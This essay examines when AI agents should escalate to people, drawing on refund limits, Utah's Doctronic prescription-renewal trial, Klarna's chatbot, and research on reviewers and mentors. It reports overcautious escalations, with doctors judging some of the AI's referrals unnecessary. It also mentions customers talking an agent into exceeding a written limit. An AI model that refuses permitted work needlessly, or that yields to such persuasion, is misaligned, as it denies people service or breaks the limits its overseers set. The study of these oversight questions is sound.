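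The limits on tools and spending work best when ordinary software enforces them. If the payment system rejects any refund above $50, the agent can't exceed the limit, however badly it misjudges a case. A written instruction is weaker because the agent has to interpret it, and a customer may talk it into an exception. The shop also needs a limit per customer, or someone could split a $400 claim into eight $50 claims.

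The rule about stopping to ask depends on the agent's judgement, because a payment system can't recognise that a remark about a rash is a report of an injury. *AgentAbstain* found that agents were no better at abstaining when a task would change something than when it wouldn't, so a developer shouldn't rely on this rule alone to prevent serious harm.

### When a task becomes hard halfway through

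Suppose a customer asks a travel company's agent to move a flight from Thursday to Friday. The agent cancels the Thursday ticket and then finds that no Friday seats are left. The task was routine when it started, but the person who takes over now has to help a customer who has no flight and whose cancellation the airline may not reverse.

Stopping therefore does more harm later in the task. Before the cancellation, stopping takes up a few minutes of an employee's time. Afterwards, the customer may miss out on other seats while waiting for help.

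The agent can prevent some of this by taking steps in a safer order. It could reserve the Friday seat before cancelling the Thursday one, and ask for approval before any step it can't undo. When it hands a case to an employee, it should list the changes it has made and any deadline the employee now faces. Otherwise the employee has to work these out while the customer waits.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

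In January 2026, Utah began a trial in which an AI from the start-up Doctronic handles requests to renew prescriptions. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically don't allow this. But Utah waived the requirements, and the US Food and Drug Administration signalled that it didn't plan to intervene.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lists 192 eligible drugs. The AI can renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed it. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Doctronic also left out all injectable drugs. A request goes through four steps:

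1. The patient proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the prescription label or pill bottle.
2. The software checks a prescription database. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, it passes the case to a doctor.
3. The AI asks about the patient's condition, side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent laboratory tests.
4. If clinical guidelines support a renewal, the AI approves it. Otherwise it escalates the case to a doctor.

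Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can send a renewal back. The prescription goes out only at the end, so the AI can stop before then without leaving anything half-finished.

The list of drugs is a coarse limit, like a robotaxi's list of permitted roads. It includes vitamin D and cough medicine, but also two blood thinners and flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that can be dangerous for someone who has had a heart attack. Renewing flecainide may be routine for one patient and a hard case for another, so the AI has to ask questions to identify the hard cases.

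Doctors check the AI in three phases. For the first 250 patients, they review every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every decision after it is made. From then on, they review 5–10% of renewals each month. Medical Economics (2026) describes a longer first phase, covering the first 250 renewals in each class of drug.

### The first five months

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* report the state's early results as percentages. The results per 100 requests are roughly as follows.

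| AI's decision | Doctors' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First doctor agrees | 66 |
| Renew | First doctor wants more information, second accepts the renewal | 4 |
| Renew | Neither doctor accepts the renewal | 2 |
| Escalate | Doctor agrees | 19 |
| Escalate | Doctor considers it overly cautious | 9 |

The state's headline figure is that at least one of two doctors accepted 97% of the recommended renewals. This figure favors the AI because the second doctor reviewed the cases in which the first had asked for more information, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. The first doctor's acceptance rate of 91% is a fairer measure. Even so, the second doctor agreed with the AI in about two-thirds of the disputed cases, so doctors often disagree with each other. According to slides in State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, reviewers agreed with the AI as often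 as with each other.

The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and they judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so they might not have noticed if it failed to ask an important question. The state has since started an independent evaluation and removed one drug from the list.

About three months into the trial, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. But a clinician was still authorising every prescription, so this is little evidence of how safe the AI would be working alone. The numbers are also small. At the rate above, 250 requests would produce 180 renewals, and even if none of those caused serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 1.7%.

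The trial was still in its first phase after seven months. Fierce Healthcare reports that doctors will check only 10% of cases in the second phase, but the agreement requires them to check every case. If the error rate stays the same, 1,000 requests would include about 22 renewals that neither doctor would accept, and a 10% sample would catch about two of them.

### The patients the AI turns away

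When the AI declined to recommend a renewal, the patient got a telehealth appointment with a person, according to state data quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026). Medical Economics describes this as a free video visit. This is a better fallback than most in the earlier cases, since a doctor takes over the whole decision and can ask further questions. But it doesn't fully answer an objection quoted in Drug Topics (2026), that the AI, unlike a pharmacist, can't measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. A doctor on a video call can't measure it either unless the patient owns a monitor.

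If the software can't confirm a patient's identity or read the label at the first step, it turns the patient away with only an email address for technical support. Patients who have lost the bottle may be the most likely to run out of tablets. The state doesn't appear to have published how many patients fail this step, or how many of those offered an appointment kept it and got the right treatment.

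In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it took effect, and called for the trial's immediate suspension. It argued that each renewal requires a clinician to reassess the patient, who might otherwise stay on an unsuitable drug for months or years (Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic*). The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a doctor was reviewing every renewal in the first phase, which answers the objection for that phase but not for later ones.

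The board described how a renewal ought to work, but Doctronic's proposal says that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If that is common, the AI's questions may be more thorough than the review they replace. The state could test this by having independent doctors review samples of ordinary and AI renewals without knowing which were which.

### Customer service at Klarna

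Klarna's chatbot operated on a much larger scale. In its first month, in early 2024, it handled 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats. Klarna said it was doing the work of 700 full-time agents (FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*). Customers reportedly resolved their problems in under 2 minutes, down from 11, and were as satisfied as with human staff.

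Both comparisons overstate the chatbot's performance if it took mostly simple questions and left the harder ones to staff. Klarna also reported 25% fewer repeat inquiries, which is better evidence that the chatbot solved problems, but the figure isn't broken down by difficulty.

In 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, acknowledged that too much emphasis on cost had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people again. CX Dive reports that Klarna wanted students, professionals and entrepreneurs, partly to replace the thousands of workers it employed through outsourcing companies. The chatbot still handled two-thirds of inquiries, so the change mainly affected the people who handled the rest.

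By early 2026, Klarna said the chatbot was doing the work of more than 850 full-time agents, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*. Sacra also describes Klarna recruiting some of its own customers to work on demand and using people for VIP service. On-demand staff could help with a surge in requests, such as the one that overwhelmed Waymo's workers. But VIP service assigns people to the most valuable customers, and a customer with a small account can have the hardest problem. Klarna has not published how often people resolve the cases the chatbot can't.

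### The work left for staff

If an AI agent handles two-thirds of the chats and the rest take twice as long on average, staff still have half of the work. They also lose the short, easy conversations between the difficult ones.

In *Expertise* (2025), the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson studied what happens to an occupation when automation removes some of its tasks. If it removes the easier ones, the remaining work requires more expertise, so fewer people qualify, wages rise and employment falls. Removing the expert tasks lets more people do the job, which lowers wages and raises employment. Their data on American occupations over about four decades fit this pattern. Accounting clerks lost routine tasks such as bookkeeping calculations and kept the ones that needed judgement, while inventory clerks lost much of the skilled part of their job.

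Autor and Thompson's theory implies that Klarna's remaining staff should be fewer, more skilled and better paid. Recruiting professionals fits this, but hiring customers by the hour may not. Their data also predate today's AI agents. An AI that suggests replies to staff could lower the expertise they need, even while another AI handles their easy chats.

When AI agents take over routine cases, the total risk depends on whether employers adapt to the change in their staff's work. A company that keeps the same staff, training and time targets may give employees cases they were never hired to handle. It also needs new experts, and if beginners used to learn by handling simple refunds and renewals, automating those tasks removes some of their training.

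### How often agents ask for help

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people used its coding agent, Claude Code. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. New users let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from checking every action to stepping in when something looked wrong.

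The agent asks more often when tasks are harder, which is encouraging, but the number of questions doesn't measure how often it should have asked and didn't. Programmers are also unusually well placed to step in, since they know the project and can often undo a change, unlike a customer service worker who picks up a stranger's half-finished booking.

### Judging the agent and the reviewers together

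A company could make an agent look safer by having it ask its reviewers about everything. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) proposed a test, READY, that also counts what happens after the agent asks. The test applies the earlier accounting identity to the agent and its reviewers together, but counts successes instead of harm.

The company first sets a target, such as 76% of cases handled correctly. It uses half of its test cases to find the cheapest rule for deciding which cases people should review, then tests that rule, unchanged, on the other half. The system qualifies only if the lower 95% confidence bound on the share of cases handled correctly is above the target, so a lucky result on a few cases isn't enough.

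The researchers tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records. One question was whether a patient in intensive care had developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave an answer and a confidence score, and audits with low scores went to a reviewer. The table shows four systems at the 76% target.

| System | Correct without review | Audits sent to people | Reviewer success needed to qualify |
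|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 69.9% | 41.6% | 89.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | Can't qualify |

Sonnet and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more human review because its confidence scores were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. GLM failed because it sent the fewest audits to people, too few for even perfect reviewers to raise the lower bound to 76%.

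The last column matters because Chatrath and colleagues did not measure the reviewers' accuracy. They assumed that reviewers would get 90% of the audits right, and acknowledge that people may do worse as the cases they receive become harder. If reviewers got only 88% right, GPT-5.6-Luna would no longer qualify. The assumption also means that no system in the study could exceed 90%, however good the agent was.

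Reviewers also saw these audits only after they were finished. If a person steps in midway, their action changes what the agent does next, so a company can't reuse saved runs to compare rules. It has to run or simulate the whole task again with the person involved. READY allows for this, but the audit study did not test it.

### A guarantee that depends on the mentor

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2025), Benjamin Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell asked whether an agent could avoid ever causing a catastrophe while learning to act alone. The agent faces a long series of situations, and in each one it can act or ask a mentor what to do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these probabilities. Small risks add up quickly, so an agent that is 99.9% safe in each situation has only about a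 37% chance of getting through 1,000 of them.

Most learning algorithms try different actions and learn from the bad results, but this doesn't work if one bad result is irreparable. Plaut, Zhu and Russell instead give the agent a mentor it can ask for help. They assume that if the mentor's action was safe in one situation, it is nearly as safe in a similar one. The agent learns to predict what the mentor would do. Before acting on a prediction, it checks whether the mentor has taken the same action in a sufficiently similar situation, and if not, it asks the mentor.

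They proved that if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern that a standard algorithm could learn, then as the number of situations grows, the share in which the agent asks for help approaches zero and its chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's. Without some such pattern, any algorithm must either keep asking for help in a fixed share of situations or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually.

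The agent is therefore only about as safe as its mentor. If the mentor would avoid catastrophe 60% of the time, the agent is guaranteed to avoid it only roughly 60% of the time. The mentor must also answer before the agent has to act, which Waymo's workers could not do during the San Francisco blackout.

The theorem also assumes that the mentor's skill stays the same as the agent asks for help less often. But skill fades without use, as Bainbridge argued, so an organisation relying on this kind of guarantee would need to keep its mentors in practice by giving them some cases the agent could have handled.

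### Pressure to widen the limits

An AI agent's owner can lose money each time the agent declines a request. According to Medical Economics, Doctronic charges $4 for a renewal and nothing for the video visit after an escalation, so it has a financial reason to escalate less. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. The state called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said it wasn't rushing to reduce it. That restraint is useful only while the state can influence when the system escalates.

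Doctronic also hopes to add drugs to its list, and Fortune (2026) reports that its founders would like to move on to new low-risk prescriptions, such as antibiotics. Nolla Health moved to new prescriptions before Doctronic. In October 2026, Utah let the company's AI write initial prescriptions for acne under physician oversight (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). By then the state had four such trials (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*), and its slides mention about 40 more proposals.

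Utah went from renewals to first prescriptions within a year, before Doctronic had finished its first phase, as far as published reports show. This doesn't prove that rivals are pushing each other into harder cases, since regulators may have become more confident. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, had already warned in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that approving one use of AI quickly leads to a much larger role than anyone first envisaged, though she considers most of the drugs on Doctronic's list low-risk. Waymo's operating domain grew in a similar way, from a few suburbs to freeways.

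Limits can also push people toward less safe alternatives. A patient whose request an AI declines may ask a general chatbot, buy the drug from a careless website or stop taking it. There seems to be no good measurement of how often this happens. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent would get 10% of the declined cases wrong, a doctor 5% and a careless tool 30%. Declining is safer if fewer than one in five of these patients use the careless tool and the rest see the doctor. If more than one in five use it, the agent would do less harm by handling the cases itself, although making it easier to see the doctor would be better still.

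### When people do worse than the AI

The case for letting AI handle harder tasks is strongest where human help is poor or unavailable. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least part of the county. A patient there who can't get a renewal from an imperfect AI may go several weeks without a blood pressure drug. Mozannar and Sontag's rule for deferral then favours using the AI, even on cases that are fairly hard for it.

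Evidence for widening the agent's role has to come from the cases it currently declines. Being right about 66 easy renewals doesn't show that it could handle the 28 requests it escalated. Utah has some such evidence: doctors judged nine of those escalations unnecessary. If the AI could pick out those nine, it would settle 81 requests in 100 instead of 72. A lower threshold would probably also let through some of the other 19, so Doctronic should test it on past requests and have doctors check the additional renewals before they reach a pharmacy.

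Each new kind of task needs its own evidence. Renewing a drug that a patient already tolerates is different from choosing one for a patient the AI has never assessed, so Doctronic's results are little help in judging Nolla. The Utah Department of Commerce was more cautious with Legion Health, whose AI renews some psychiatric drugs. The AI can't renew antipsychotics, and it must hand over to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania or pregnancy. Those rules could stay in place even if the AI performed well enough to be allowed to renew more drugs, because in these cases a missed warning could do far more harm than an unnecessary appointment.
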